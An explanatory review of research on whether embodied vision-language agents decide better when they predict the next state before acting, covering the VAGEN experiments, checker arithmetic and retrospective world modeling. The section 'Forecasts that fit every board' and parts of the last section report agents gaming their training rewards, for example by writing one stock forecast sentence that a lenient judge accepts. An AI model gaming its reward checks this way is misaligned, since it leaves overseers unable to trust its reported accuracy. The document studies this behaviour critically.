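# Predicting the next state before acting: does it improve the decisions of embodied vision-language agents?

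## What it means for an agent to predict before it acts

Embodied vision-language agents are AI systems that take in camera images and written instructions and act over many steps in a simulated or physical environment, such as a game grid, a furnished apartment or a table with a robot arm. Most of these agents use one of two kinds of model. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and generates text. A VLM agent is a VLM that acts over several turns by writing its actions as words, such as "Left" or "moveahead". A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a VLM trained further to output robot actions, such as gripper displacements. VLA models commonly output an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot executes before the model receives its next image.

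Some agents choose an action directly from the current image. Others first produce a sentence, a picture or an internal representation of what will come next, and then act. This extra step is called forward prediction. The case for it is intuitive, since an agent that foresees a collision can avoid it. But prediction takes time and computation, and a wrong forecast can lead the agent to replace a good action with a bad one. Comparisons between the two designs are hard to interpret because an agent that predicts usually differs from one that doesn't in several ways at once. It may have learned to predict during training, it may generate a prediction when it makes a decision, and it may use predictions to choose between actions. Any of these could explain a better score.

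### State, observation, policy, world model

Such tasks are usually described formally as partially observable Markov decision processes, as in *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a framework for training VLM agents by trial, error and reward. At turn t the environment has a state s_t, which is how the world actually is, including whatever lies behind the camera. The agent receives an observation o_t, a partial view of that state, and outputs an action a_t. The environment then moves to a new state according to a transition function P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) and returns a reward (a number that records progress on the task) and a new observation.

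Some agents see much more of their environment than others. A picture of a whole game board contains nearly everything that matters, so an agent that makes a mistake has misread the picture or miscalculated a move. A robot in an apartment sees one room from one angle and has to turn or walk to see more, so it can also make mistakes because it lacks information. To predict, it has to guess at things no image has shown yet.

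A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to an agent's actions, given what the agent has received so far. A direct policy outputs the action with no intermediate reasoning or prediction. In a chain of thought, the model generates intermediate steps, in text or images, before its action.

In the broad sense, a world model is a model of how the environment changes, used to predict future states or observations. Researchers disagree about what else the term requires. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Step Toward World Models*, trace the idea to the 1960s and list competing usages, some centred on generating realistic video and others on predicting compact internal states from actions. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, define a world model as one that predicts how task-relevant aspects of the environment may evolve, given the history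 of interaction and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) requires the model to predict how the future changes under the robot's actions, so generating a plausible video is not enough. A network that turns "put the cup on the shelf" into a video of a cup arriving on a shelf meets the broad definition but not this one, because it cannot predict what would happen if the gripper closed two centimetres further left.

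The idea long predates vision-language models. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan or to practise. Wang and colleagues trace this work through four systems. Visual Foresight predicted future camera images for a robot's candidate motions, and PlaNet predicted compact internal states instead. Dreamer learned its policy from imagined sequences of events, and MuZero searched through learned dynamics without reconstructing images. Among methods that use language models, ReAct (2022) interleaved written reasoning with actions, and in 2023 Shibo Hao and colleagues prompted a language model to serve as its own world model, predicting the state after each candidate step so that a search procedure could compare the candidates.

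### One turn of FrozenLake, three ways

FrozenLake is a small grid puzzle in which a player must cross a frozen lake to a goal without falling into a hole. The version in *VAGEN* has a four-by-four grid. The agent sees a picture of it, may output up to three moves per turn, and has three turns. Every board needs at least five moves, so no agent can finish in a single turn. A board might look like this, with P for the player, O for a hole and G for the goal:

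```
P . . .
. O . O
. . . O
O . . G
```

When an agent is trained to output only moves, it answers "Down, Down, Right", and we can't tell from this whether it detected the holes.

An agent that reasons freely can write any text before answering, so its reasoning may or may not include a forecast. In one sample response in the appendix of *VAGEN*, the model identifies a present at the bottom right as the goal and answers "Down, Down, Down". Its reasoning never mentions holes, but on the board above, those three moves would drop the player into the hole in the bottom-left corner.

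The third agent has to fill in a fixed form. It first describes the grid: the player is in the top-left corner, with a hole diagonally below and to the right. It then drafts a move, "Down, Down, Right". Next it predicts the result: the player will be in the third row and second column, directly below a hole, with the goal one row down and two columns to the right. Only then does it output its answer. (Describing and predicting is the fullest of five formats that Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared.)

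All three agents might end up with the same moves, but the text before those moves differs. A language model generates each piece of its output based on everything before it, so a sentence about a hole changes the probabilities of the moves that follow. Suppose the third agent had drafted "Right, Down, Down". An accurate forecast would put the player in a hole after the second move, and the model would generate its final answer with that forecast in its context. The format lets the model correct its draft but doesn't force it to, and any correction is limited by the accuracy of the forecast.

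Forecasts in this format can contain almost no information. In another sample response in the same appendix, the model predicts that "The player will move to the left or down", which restates the intended moves and names no position. The prompt also warns that the tiles are slippery and that the player may slide sideways, but Wang and colleagues switched slipping off in the game. A model that believed the warning would have to forecast several possible positions, although each move has only one result. At the next turn the agent receives a new picture and describes the grid again, so a mistaken forecast does not become its belief about the board, though the forecast's text stays in the context.

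### What form a prediction takes

Text is the form of prediction that takes the least compute. A post by the Stanford AI Lab gives the example "If I close the gripper, I'll be holding the red cube". A person or a program can check such a sentence against what happens next. Text is also coarse, and this example leaves out how far the gripper is from the cube's edge, which may determine whether the grasp works.

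A prediction can also be an image or a video of the near future. Most generators make one by denoising, which turns random noise into a picture in repeated steps, and each step takes computing time while the robot waits. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) points out that colour video is abundant on the internet but encodes the layout of a scene only implicitly. Depth images and point clouds (sets of points in three-dimensional space) encode it directly, but far less of that data exists.

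A network can forecast an internal representation, a list of numbers that summarises the scene, without ever turning it into pixels. The argument for this is that pixels include many details that don't matter for the task, such as lighting, texture and sensor noise, and a model that must reproduce them uses capacity on them. However, developers can't look at the forecast, and Zhang and colleagues note that it becomes hard to tell whether a policy is using real information about the future or only features that correlate with the task. Intermediate forms between pixels and these numbers include the future paths of a few tracked points and lists of true-or-false facts ("the cup is on the shelf").

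Finally, the forecast can come from outside the model. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gives an agent a simulator as a tool, and at each step the agent either acts in the environment or tries an action in simulation first. If the simulator is an exact copy of the environment, its forecasts have no error, so any remaining failures come from when the agent calls it and how it uses the forecasts.

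### What a prediction is for

It is hard to tell from a prediction's form what it is used for. Prediction may be used only for training. Developers train a network to predict both what comes next and what to do, hoping that predicting what comes next will teach it about motion and contact, and they keep only the actions at run time. This is called video co-training when the network learns to predict future video. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites the example of the robot policy GR-1, which learned to predict images and actions jointly but needs only the actions once deployed.

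The same survey contrasts GR-1 with Seer, a policy that must keep predicting for as long as it runs because its actions depend on a predicted future. Seer turns its forecast into an action through inverse dynamics, which means inferring the action that leads from one state to another. If the forecast shows the gripper ten centimetres lower, the inverse dynamics model supplies the motor commands that lower it. Some systems keep the forecast inside a single network, while others, as *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes, output it as a picture of a subgoal or a planned route for a separate controller to follow.

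An agent can also use prediction to rank actions. It proposes several, predicts where each one leads, scores the predicted outcomes and executes the best. This requires a way to score outcomes and a world model in the narrow sense, meaning one that takes the candidate action as input. A single system can use prediction in several of these ways. For example, if an agent earns reward during training for accurate forecasts and also writes a forecast before each move, prediction is both a training signal and an input, and we can't tell from its final score which use helped. *Physical AI* therefore recommends that evaluations specify what the model predicts, which component uses the prediction and what computation remains at run time.

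### The factorisation

The use of prediction as an input has a compact mathematical form. Let o be the current observation, a the action and v the predicted future. Then

p(a|o) = ∫ p(v|o) p(a|o,v) dv

The probability of an action given the current view is a sum over every possible future. Each term is the probability of that future given the view, multiplied by the probability of the action given both the view and that future. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) writes the decision rule of many world action models this way. A world action model is a robot policy built on a video generator that learns to predict future video and actions together. The paper's version of the rule adds the task instruction to o and uses a for a whole action chunk.

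With only two possible futures, the integral is a sum. Suppose a robot must get its arm past a box on a table, and its model predicts that the arm will end up to the left of the box with probability 0.6 and to the right with probability 0.4. The robot moves left with probability 0.9 given the first future and 0.2 given the second, so the overall probability of moving left is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A direct policy could output 0.62 without this calculation.

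The factorisation is an identity that holds for any variable v, so writing a policy this way does not by itself make it better. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves this for agents that learn by copying demonstrations. If a direct policy and a predict-then-act policy have the same demonstrations and the same information when they act, both learn perfectly, and the predictor samples futures in proportion to their probability, then both learn the demonstrator's distribution of actions.

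Real systems break these assumptions, which can create practical differences. Knowing the future makes the action easier to infer, which can help a network learn from limited data, although at run time the future is a guess. A video predictor can also learn from ordinary footage with no recorded robot actions, which gives a direct policy nothing to copy. The sampling assumption also matters. Yu gives a case in which two futures have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and each goes with its own action. An agent that samples a future reproduces the 60/40 split, while an agent that always picks the likelier future always takes the first action. This changes its behaviour, for better or worse, without adding any knowledge of the world.

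Ranking actions falls outside this identity because it requires predicting what would happen if the agent took a particular action, including one that no demonstrator tried. In Yu's example, the demonstrator always takes action 0, which yields 1/2, and never takes action 1, which yields 1 in one possible world and 0 in another. The demonstrations are identical in both worlds, so no amount of training on them can reveal which world the agent is in, and an agent that copies them perfectly may get 1/2 less than it could have. Trying action 1 once would show which world it is in. Predicting the consequences of untried actions therefore takes either experience beyond the demonstrations or assumptions strong enough to replace it.

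### A checker that must beat the agent

Predicting the result of a drafted action helps an agent only if the prediction is accurate enough. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, exactly one of which is right, and its direct policy picks the right one 70% of the time. A checker then predicts whether the drafted action will succeed, and the agent switches to the other action if the checker predicts failure. The checker is correct with probability q, whether the draft is right or wrong.

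| Draft | Checker predicts | Agent | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | success | keeps it | success | 0.7 × q |
| right | failure | switches | failure | 0.7 × (1 − q) |
| wrong | failure | switches | success | 0.3 × q |
| wrong | success | keeps it | failure | 0.3 × (1 − q) |

The two successful rows add up to 0.7q + 0.3q = q, so the agent's final success rate equals the checker's accuracy and no longer depends on the original 70%. Checking therefore helps only if q exceeds 0.7. A checker that is right 90% of the time raises the agent's success rate to 90%, but one that is right 60% of the time lowers it to 60%, even though it is better than a coin toss.

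A checker may not be equally good at judging right and wrong drafts. Let c be the chance that it approves a right draft and w the chance that it catches a wrong one; final success is then 0.7c + 0.3w. With c = 0.95 and w = 0.5, the agent reaches 81.5%, because the checker rarely rejects a right draft. This difference matters when one model both drafts and checks, since the error behind a wrong draft may also affect the forecast. If w is zero, success is at most 70%, and every false alarm lowers it.

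The checker must be more accurate when the agent has more moves to choose from. Suppose one of four moves is right, and the agent replaces a rejected draft with a random choice among the other three. Switching away from a wrong move then succeeds only a third of the time. If drafts are right 70% of the time and the checker judges right and wrong drafts with equal accuracy q, the final success rate is 0.7q + 0.1q = 0.8q. The checker therefore improves on the draft alone only if q is above 87.5%.

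Evidence from text-only planning fits this arithmetic. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024), search and repeated correction worked well when a perfect checker judged the candidate plans, but most of the open-source language models tested were mediocre judges. GPT-4, then among the strongest models available, was the best judge on all three datasets. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but the threshold moves as they improve, because a better model also drafts better actions.

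### What the test environments ask of an agent

Most of the environments below score agents by success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent completes the task. The two grid puzzles are FrozenLake and Sokoban. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *VAGEN* uses a six-by-six Sokoban board with one box.

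In 3D object navigation, the agent sees a simulated home in the first person and has to reach an object that the instruction may describe only indirectly, such as something luminous to read by at night. It moves in fixed steps, turns by 90 degrees, and succeeds if it stops close enough to the object. In vision-language navigation, the agent has to follow a whole route. Liu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Multimedia*, describe this task as moving through visual environments guided only by natural-language instructions. R2R-CE gives the agent English directions through 3D scans of real buildings and requires it to walk in small steps and turns, whereas the original R2R benchmark let it jump between fixed viewpoints. RxR-CE has the same setup as R2R-CE, but with longer routes and instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu.

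In the manipulation tasks that *VAGEN* takes from ManiSkill, a robot simulator, a VLM agent controls a simulated arm with commands such as pick(x, y, z) to place, stack or align objects or to operate a drawer. The prompt lists the objects' coordinates, and the agent must match them to the objects in the image. Listing the coordinates removes much of the difficulty of perception, but planning remains difficult.

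VLA models and world action models control the arm directly. They are commonly tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in suites that vary the spatial arrangement, objects, goal or task length. Yuan and colleagues train on 500 demonstrations for each of four ten-task suites and test on the same 40 tasks. Such a test is in distribution, meaning its conditions resemble those of training. LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO test out of distribution. LIBERO-Plus alters features such as camera angle, lighting, layout and instruction wording. LIBERO-PRO changes the objects, their starting positions, the instruction or the surroundings to expose policies that have memorised the original scenes.

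RoboTwin 2.0 has more than 50 simulated tasks for two arms working together, in both tidy and heavily randomised scenes. A good score on the randomised scenes does not always show that a policy can handle unfamiliar ones. Yuan and colleagues, following earlier work, train on 25,000 randomised demonstrations and 2,500 tidy ones, so both kinds of scene are in distribution. RoboCasa simulates kitchens, where a robot opens cabinets, carries food and operates appliances. DROID is primarily a large dataset of demonstrations that people recorded by remotely controlling real robot arms in many homes, offices and laboratories. Researchers who train on it usually test on the same model of arm, often in rooms that do not appear in the recordings.

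## Training one small model with five reasoning formats

In October 2025, Wang and colleagues tested forecasting by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open VLM from Alibaba with about three billion parameters, on five tasks under five different rules about what it had to write before acting. The model, tasks and training method stayed the same, so any difference in score ought to come from what the model had to write, though several features of the results weaken that inference.

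The tasks were Sokoban, FrozenLake, object navigation, arm manipulation and SVG reconstruction. In SVG reconstruction, the agent sees an image and has two turns to reproduce it in SVG code, a text format that describes a drawing as shapes and coordinates. The score is the drawing's similarity to the target, not a success rate. The agent's actions don't change an environment, so there is little to forecast.

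Wang and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent plays many episodes, and a second network, the critic, estimates at each point how much reward is still to come. PPO then raises the probability of the tokens (word fragments) that led to more reward than the critic expected and lowers the probability of the others. The agent earns 10 points for success and loses 0.1 for each step before that. It also earns 0.5 for each turn in which its response follows the required format, and this reward taught the model to write in five different ways. In Sokoban, the agent earns an additional point for each box on its target, and in manipulation it earns additional points for completing stages of the task.

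### One draft, then one forecast

The five formats ask for these pieces of text, in this order:

| Format | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | action |
| Free reasoning | any text, then action |
| State estimation | description of the current state, draft action, action |
| Transition modeling | draft action, predicted next state, action |
| World modeling (both combined) | description of the current state, draft action, predicted next state, action |

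In both formats that require a forecast, the model drafts a plan before forecasting, as in the FrozenLake example above. It doesn't have to draft a second plan, so it examines one action instead of comparing several. The format reward depends only on the layout of the response, so a model could forecast a bad outcome, output the same moves, and still receive the reward.

Each forecast also has to cover a whole turn, which can include up to three moves in the puzzles, five in navigation and two commands in manipulation. This makes errors in the middle of a plan easy to miss. In one sample response in the appendix, the arm must put an apple in a drawer and then close the drawer. The model plans the whole task at once and predicts that the apple will be in the drawer and the drawer closed, but its answer lists three commands, one more than the turn allows. The forecast repeats the instruction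 and doesn't reveal the mistake.

### Where the gains come from

The scores below come from the test after training. The untrained model's scores are there for reference.

| Format | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Navigation | Manipulation | SVG | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| No reasoning | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
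| Free reasoning | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| State estimation | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Transition modeling | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| World modeling | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The combined format has a clear lead in the overall column, and Wang and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning about both the present and the next state is crucial for such agents. A Stanford AI Lab post about the same work goes further, stating that the combined format is best across all tasks. It also ranks the formats by their gain over no reasoning, with state estimation at 18% and free reasoning at 12%. Both claims conflict with the post's own score table, where free reasoning beats state estimation overall and transition modeling has the best FrozenLake score.

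The contribution of the forecast is easier to see in the differences between rows.

| Change | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Navigation | Manipulation | SVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft and forecast in place of free reasoning | −0.16 | +0.08 | −0.05 | +0.16 | −0.01 |
| Forecast added to a description | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.91 | 0.00 |
| Description added to a forecast | +0.20 | −0.05 | +0.17 | +0.09 | +0.01 |

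The forecast alone is only slightly better than free reasoning overall, scoring 0.68 against 0.67, and it does worse on Sokoban and navigation. Adding the forecast to a description of the current state raises the score by 0.03 to 0.05 on three tasks and by 0.91 on manipulation. Manipulation accounts for about 0.18 of the combined format's 0.20 overall lead over state estimation.

On Sokoban and navigation, describing the current scene matters more than forecasting the next state. Agents that had to forecast without first describing the scene did worse than agents free to reason in any format, and requiring the description added 0.20 and 0.17. This makes sense if many failures begin with misreading the image, since a forecast that starts from the wrong position will also be wrong.

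The baseline for the manipulation result is odd. The state estimation agent failed every test on all four subtasks (placing, stacking, aligning and operating a drawer), while the free-reasoning agent had a perfect score on placing and aligning. It is hard to see why an instruction to describe the table first would make an agent fail at both. More likely, the state estimation agent's training run failed to get started, in which case the jump from 0.00 to 0.91 mostly measures the difference between a failed run and a successful one.

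Free reasoning is a better baseline for manipulation, and the forecast improved on it in one subtask. Free reasoning and transition modeling both scored 1.00 on placing, 0.63 on stacking and 1.00 on aligning. On the drawer, free reasoning scored 0.00, transition modeling 0.63 and the combined format 0.88. This is the best evidence for forecasting in the experiment, and a forecast could plausibly help here because operating a drawer takes several dependent steps.

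### An agent that stopped trying to navigate

The row without reasoning matters most for whether agents should predict before acting, because it is the only direct policy. Its overall score of 0.28 may not be strong evidence against acting directly, because the navigation and FrozenLake runs probably collapsed. Training lowered the model's navigation score from 0.24 to 0.00 and its FrozenLake score from 0.14 to 0.09, and it should not make an agent worse at the task it trains on.

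The format reward is one possible explanation. A no-reasoning agent earns 0.5 per turn for any well-formed action, or 2 points over navigation's four turns, whether or not it makes progress. If success is rare early in training, the agent may settle on one safe response and stop exploring. The comparison with the untrained model is also imperfect. Wang and colleagues prompted that model to reason freely before acting, so its score of 0.24 may include some benefit from reasoning.

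The no-reasoning agent matched free reasoning on Sokoban, at 0.57, and came within 0.02 of it on SVG, the two tasks it learned. These results suggest that a small model can learn to act directly on some tasks. The other three results reflect how hard the agent was to train more than how well a competent direct policy would do. A fair comparison would need a direct agent that had learned to navigate, perhaps by copying the moves of the agents that reason.

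The scores also depend heavily on the training algorithm. Wang and colleagues kept the combined format and swapped PPO for other variants:

- Plain PPO scored 0.26 overall. It also trained the model to reproduce the images and text it had received, which the model never generates.
- GRPO, which has no critic and compares groups of attempts with one another, scored 0.54.
- A version of PPO that gives every token in a turn the same credit scored 0.55.
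- Their own baseline scored 0.76.

The four agents wrote in the same format, yet their scores differed by up to 0.50, more than the gap between any two formats. GRPO had the best navigation score, 0.85 against the baseline's 0.79. The best format may depend on the training algorithm.

### How much of this is noise?

Wang and colleagues do not report how many test episodes each score is based on, or any repeated training runs with different random seeds, so readers have to estimate the noise from the scores themselves.

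All the manipulation subtask scores are multiples of one eighth (0.63 is five eighths and 0.88 is seven eighths), which suggests that each subtask had eight test episodes. If so, free reasoning opened the drawer in none of eight attempts and transition modeling in five. If the two agents were equally good, a difference this large would occur about one time in forty, so chance in the test episodes is an unlikely explanation. But one agent may have learned to open the drawer, and the other not, because of chance differences between their training runs. The same caution applies to the gap between 0.82 for transition modeling and 0.91 for the combined format, which is three episodes out of 32.

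The puzzle and navigation tests probably used more episodes. If each score came from 128, a success rate near 0.6 would have a standard error of about 0.04. The difference between two such rates would have a standard error of about 0.06, which is larger than the gains of 0.03 to 0.05 from adding a forecast. Detecting a true difference of 0.05 with reasonable confidence would take roughly 1,500 independent episodes per agent.

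Variation between training runs comes on top of this. As a hint of its size, free reasoning scored 0.43 on Sokoban in a separate appendix experiment and 0.57 in the main results, with what seem to be the same model, task and format.

### Sentences, symbols or coordinates

A more precise forecast should be better at catching errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the model on the combined format with three ways of writing the current and predicted states. In natural language, the model might write that the box is to the right of the player. In symbols, it draws the board as rows of characters, like the FrozenLake map above. In the structured version, it writes a dictionary of coordinates, such as a player at (4, 2) and a box at (3, 2).

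| Representation | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Structured coordinates | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Symbols | 0.49 | 0.49 | not tested |

The least precise representation scored highest on both puzzles. Using coordinates cut the Sokoban score by more than half. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little symbolic notation to use it well, and that it made mistakes when reading exact coordinates off an image. A sentence such as "the box is above the player" leaves out the distance, but it is more likely to be true.

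In manipulation, the prompt already lists the objects' coordinates, so the model can copy them. The structured format did slightly better there, a difference of one episode if the tests had 32. Wang and colleagues chose it for their later manipulation runs and kept natural language for everything else.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

Nothing so far rewards the agent for being right about the next state. The forecast affects training only through the final outcome, and an agent with a poor forecast and a lucky move earns as much as an agent with a good one. Wang and colleagues therefore built a second version, called VAGEN-Full, whose reward at each turn has three parts:

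r_t = R(s_t, a_t) + r_format + r_reason

R(s_t, a_t) is the reward from the task, r_format is the payment for layout, and r_reason is the new part:

r_reason = β_s · match(ŝ_t, s_t) + β_w · match(ŝ_{t+1}, s_{t+1})

Here ŝ_t is the agent's description of the current state, and s_t is the true state, which the simulator supplies. ŝ_{t+1} is the agent's forecast, and s_{t+1} is the state that actually followed. Each match score is either binary (0 or 1) or a value in between, and both weights, β_s and β_w, are 0.5. A turn with the right layout, an accurate description and an accurate forecast earns 1.5 before any reward for progress. Three such turns earn 4.5, almost half the 10 points for solving the puzzle.

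Wang and colleagues first measured the match with CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image, but it was not sensitive enough to spatial detail. So they used a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, as the judge instead. For Sokoban, the simulator's positions become sentences such as "box0 is at the same row and to the left of the player", and the judge checks whether the agent's text agrees with them. In manipulation tasks, coordinates count as correct within 10 millimetres. A full Sokoban or FrozenLake training run used about 23 million judging tokens and 40 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

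The judge's instructions are lenient in places. In FrozenLake, a forecast must give the goal's direction from the player, but the step-by-step rules do not require it to mention holes, the only danger in the game. An agent can therefore earn full marks for a forecast that omits them. The forecast also counts as correct whenever the player ends the turn on the goal.

### Giving credit turn by turn

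Rewarding accuracy at every turn helps little if training doesn't distinguish between the turns. In the baseline version, the task reward for the whole episode arrives at the last token, and the algorithm passes it backward through every token of every turn. If the episode fails, the algorithm penalizes a good forecast in the first turn as much as a bad one in the third.

Wang and colleagues split the calculation into two levels. They first compute an advantage for each turn, meaning how much better the turn went than the critic expected:

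δ_t = r_t + γ V_{t+1} − V_t

A_t = δ_t + γ λ A_{t+1}

V_t is the critic's value estimate at turn t, γ discounts later reward, and λ sets how much the critic's prediction errors at later turns count toward the advantages of earlier turns. The algorithm then assigns each turn's advantage to its last token and passes it backward through that turn's tokens only.

A made-up Sokoban episode with two turns shows the effect. In the first turn the agent describes the current state and predicts the next one correctly, then moves sensibly. Its reward is 1.5 minus the step penalty of 0.1, or 1.4. In the second turn it gets both the description and the prediction wrong and pushes the box into a corner, so it receives only the layout reward and r_2 is 0.4. If the critic's estimates are 5 for the first turn and 6 for the second, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the second turn's advantage is 0.4 + 0 − 6 = −5.6.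 For the first turn, δ is 1.4 + 6 − 5 = 2.4 and the advantage is 2.4 + 0.5 × (−5.6) = −0.4. Training therefore discourages the second response strongly and the first only slightly.

The two additions together raised the overall score from 0.76 to 0.82. Sokoban rose from 0.61 to 0.79, which accounts for more than half of the improvement. FrozenLake gained 0.03, navigation 0.02, SVG 0.01 and manipulation 0.06. The manipulation agent appears to have switched from sentences to coordinates between the two versions, and that switch alone had added 0.03.

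Wang and colleagues compared the two additions using training curves. Turn-level credit gave large but unstable gains, the accuracy reward gave steadier ones, and the combination was the most stable. A later paper, *What You Think is What You See* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), reports test scores. Removing the accuracy reward from the full version lowered the Sokoban score from 0.79 to 0.63, almost back to the baseline's 0.61, but lowered FrozenLake and navigation by only 0.02 each. On this evidence, the accuracy reward produced nearly all of the Sokoban gain. But that reward covers descriptions as well as forecasts, and neither paper reports a run that rewards only one of them. Since descriptions helped more than forecasts on Sokoban in the earlier comparison, the gain may come as much from reading the board better as from predicting better.

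The benefit also varies with the model. The two additions raised the Sokoban score from 0.63 to 0.92 with a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen, but only from 0.36 to 0.39 with InternVL3-2B, a smaller model from a different family. Turn-level credit can also help an agent that isn't required to forecast. Adding it to free reasoning raised the score on one task from 0.39 to 0.62, but the Sokoban score stayed at 0.43.

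VAGEN-Full scored 0.82, beating every commercial model that Wang and colleagues tried, including GPT-5 at 0.75, o3 at 0.73 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.67. All the commercial models scored 0.00 on the drawer task. The ranking covers 2025 models, and the 2026 papers use the same generation. The comparison was also uneven, because the small model had trained for 30 to 40 processor-hours on each of the four interactive tasks, while the commercial models received only a prompt. For several of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Wang and colleagues list a cap of 150 or 400 tokens per response, which leaves little room to reason.

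### Forecasts that fit every board

An agent rewarded for accuracy can learn shortcuts that make it seem accurate. Wang and colleagues found this in FrozenLake. Early in training, the agent wrote varied, often muddled descriptions of holes and directions. Late in training, it wrote "The player will be at the position of the gift" (the gift is the goal) on very different boards, including some where the player was still some distance from the gift at the end of the turn.

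The judge's rules help explain why this earns reward. Any forecast counts as correct when the player reaches the goal, so an agent that usually gets there can write the same sentence each time and usually be rewarded. The sentence is true in those cases, but it doesn't show which route is safe, so it can't help the agent choose its moves. The behaviour was stronger with turn-level credit, which made the agent better at finding whatever the judge would accept.

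As a remedy, Wang and colleagues had the language model convert each response into a dictionary of objects and relations, which a program compared with the true state. The comparison produced an F1 score, which is high only if the response states most of the true facts and few false ones. They also kept a list of the agent's most frequent sentences and penalized repetition. In Sokoban, this penalty was 0.1 and applied only to responses that matched a listed sentence and scored below 0.7.

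Some of the repetition was unrelated to the judge, because the agents' language became shorter and more uniform during training with or without the accuracy reward. Eventually, little varied except the direction words. These tasks may require only a short template, so uniform text is not itself a sign of gaming. But it makes it harder to tell from the text whether the model is working out a consequence or just filling in a template.

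### Asking what caused the change

In the baseline version, the agent forecasts the next state before acting, and nothing compares the forecast with what happens. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Prediction* that this lets the agent believe a move works when it does nothing, such as pushing a box through a wall. Their method, Retrospective World Modeling, keeps the forecast but also has the agent say, after each new image, which action would best explain the change since the previous one. This is inverse dynamics, used here as a check during training rather than to control the agent.

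The agent first describes the new state. It then gives each available action a whole-number score from −5 to 5 for how well it explains the change from the previous description to the current one. After that it drafts its next action, forecasts the result and answers, as before. The self-consistency reward for the earlier action is

r = (score of the action taken − highest score among the other actions) / 10

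where 10 is the width of the scoring scale. Suppose the agent moved right and then scored up, down, left and right as −1, 0, 0 and 5. The best alternative has 0, so the reward is (5 − 0)/10 = 0.5. If it had scored them −1, −5, 5 and −5, it would have attributed the change to a move left, and the reward would be (−5 − 5)/10 = −1. Manipulation commands have continuous coordinates, so there the reward is zero for the wrong type of command and otherwise shrinks with the distance between the inferred and actual coordinates.

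This reward needs no outside judge, but the agent could cheat in a different way, by copying its last move from the conversation history instead of inferring it. When Liu and colleagues let the agent see the full history, the method did no better than ordinary forecasting, with success rates of 0.39 against 0.41 on Sokoban and 0.40 against 0.43 on FrozenLake. When they computed the scores from the two descriptions alone, the success rate rose to 0.58 on Sokoban and 0.75 on FrozenLake. The reward also needs a small weight. On Sokoban, a weight of 0.1 worked, but a weight of 0.5 halved the success rate to 0.29 because the agent learned to produce explainable moves instead of solving the puzzle.

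The main results compare the method with Liu and colleagues' reruns of VAGEN. The base versions use only the task and format rewards, and the full versions add the judge and turn-level credit.

| Task | VAGEN base | Retrospective base | VAGEN full | Retrospective full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6×6 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Sokoban, 8×8 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| FrozenLake | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
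| Navigation | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Manipulation | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Overall | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The retrospective agents lead in every row, and most of the gaps are larger than the small differences between VAGEN's formats. Liu and colleagues tested on 128 cases and repeated the evaluation three times, but they do not report repeating the training. The overall figure averages nine scores, four of which are for manipulation subtasks where the agents score close to the maximum. If the four tasks are weighted equally, the gap between the full versions grows from 0.10 to about 0.14.

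Liu and colleagues also trained agents on 6×6 Sokoban boards and tested them on 8×8 ones, and they describe their method as generalising better. It keeps its lead over VAGEN on the larger boards, but its scores fall by at least as much. The retrospective base agent's score dropped by 0.12 and the VAGEN base agent's by 0.08, while both full agents' scores dropped by 0.06.

The source of the gains is less clear. Liu and colleagues define the base version of their method as having no self-consistency reward, yet their ablations report the same Sokoban and FrozenLake scores, 0.58 and 0.75, as results obtained with that reward. The extra question in the agent's text produced the gains if the definition is right, but the reward produced at least part of them if the ablations are right. Either way, both the VAGEN agents and the retrospective agents forecast the next state, so comparing them cannot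 measure the value of forecasting itself.

On Sokoban, more than 95% of the retrospective agent's actions had a useful effect, while the VAGEN agent peaked at about 80% and often walked into walls. A move into a wall leaves the board unchanged, so the descriptions before and after it are the same and rarely identify a single action. The reward may therefore work partly by discouraging moves that do nothing, which would help even if the agent's forecasts did not improve. Liu and colleagues also used the consistency score to filter out doubtful actions at run time, with no extra training. The filter improved on VAGEN by about 5%, compared with more than 40% when the score was part of training.

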